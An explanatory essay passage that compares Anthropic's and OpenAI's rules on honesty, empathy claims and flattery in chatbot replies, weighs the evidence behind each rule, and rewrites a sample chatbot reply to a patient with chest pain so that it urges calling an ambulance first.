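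Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on general principles, although it does not fully cover some of the company's specialised models. It is stricter about honesty than ordinary manners are. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes a passage saying that Claude "should not even tell" white lies that make people feel good, such as praising an unwelcome gift. If a model feels nothing, writing "I feel your fear" to soothe a patient would be such a lie. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes its rule that Claude must never deceive people into thinking they are talking with a person.

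The Decoder reports that Anthropic now avoids most fixed rules because they can backfire, giving the example "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". In Axios's *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Anthropic's Amanda Askell says of flattery that telling someone something hard to hear can be a way of caring for them. *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026) quotes OpenAI's February 2025 rules, which likewise allowed the assistant to "politely push back".

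OpenAI presents its rules on tone with sample replies, not data. Some of them nevertheless have experiments behind them, while others rest on complaints or on a moral judgement:

| Rule | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Don't claim feelings or shared experience (OpenAI) | Experiments: such lines cost authenticity in Seitz's study and lost more under an AI label in Rubin's |
| Don't just reply that you are a model without feelings (OpenAI) | No direct test |
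| Avoid unrealistic reassurance (OpenAI) | Mixed studies of doctors' reassurance |
| Avoid "therapy speak" (OpenAI) | Complaints from users and from Huang's parents |
| Disagree when the user is wrong (both) | Experiments by Cheng and colleagues on the effects of agreement |
| No white lies, no passing for a person (Anthropic) | A moral judgement, which holds even if deception comforts people |

### The chest-pain reply, rewritten

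Suppose a chatbot first answers the patient like this:

"I'm so sorry to hear that. I understand your worry and I feel your fear. Please try not to worry, chest pain is usually just a strained muscle. I will do my best to help you. When did the pain start?"

Five changes would improve it:

1. Start with "Please call an ambulance now." The symptoms require this whatever the tone, but whether its position in the reply changes how soon patients call is untested.
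2. Replace "Please try not to worry" and the sentence about muscles with an explanation of both possibilities. Trials with back-pain patients found that explanation eases worry a little. For chatbots and chest pain, this is untested.
3. Replace "I understand your worry and I feel your fear" with "That sounds frightening." Experiments have tested this kind of change, though with imagined illnesses or everyday troubles. This exact pair of sentences is untested.
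4. Cut "I'm so sorry to hear that." Sympathy did not significantly raise trust in Seitz's chatbot. Leaving it out of an emergency reply to save space is untested.
5. Turn the vague promise and the question into one specific offer for the time after the call. Seitz tested only the vague promise, so this is untested too. Asking people to say more earned points in the coaching experiment, but here the question would delay the call.

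The reply then reads:

"Please call an ambulance now. Pain that spreads to your arms can be a sign of a heart attack. Pain that gets worse when you breathe or move often comes from a strained muscle, but I can't tell the two apart from here. That sounds frightening. A heart tracing can help show what is wrong. While you wait, I can help you write down when the pain started and which medicines you take."

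No doctor can check this message before it goes out at two in the morning, so the editing method can't be used here, where an invented fact would do the most harm. A clinic could ask its doctors to write the emergency wording in advance and let a model adapt only the details, under rules like Luo's. The messages would be somewhat stiff, like Seitz's scripts, but a patient who needs an ambulance may not mind.
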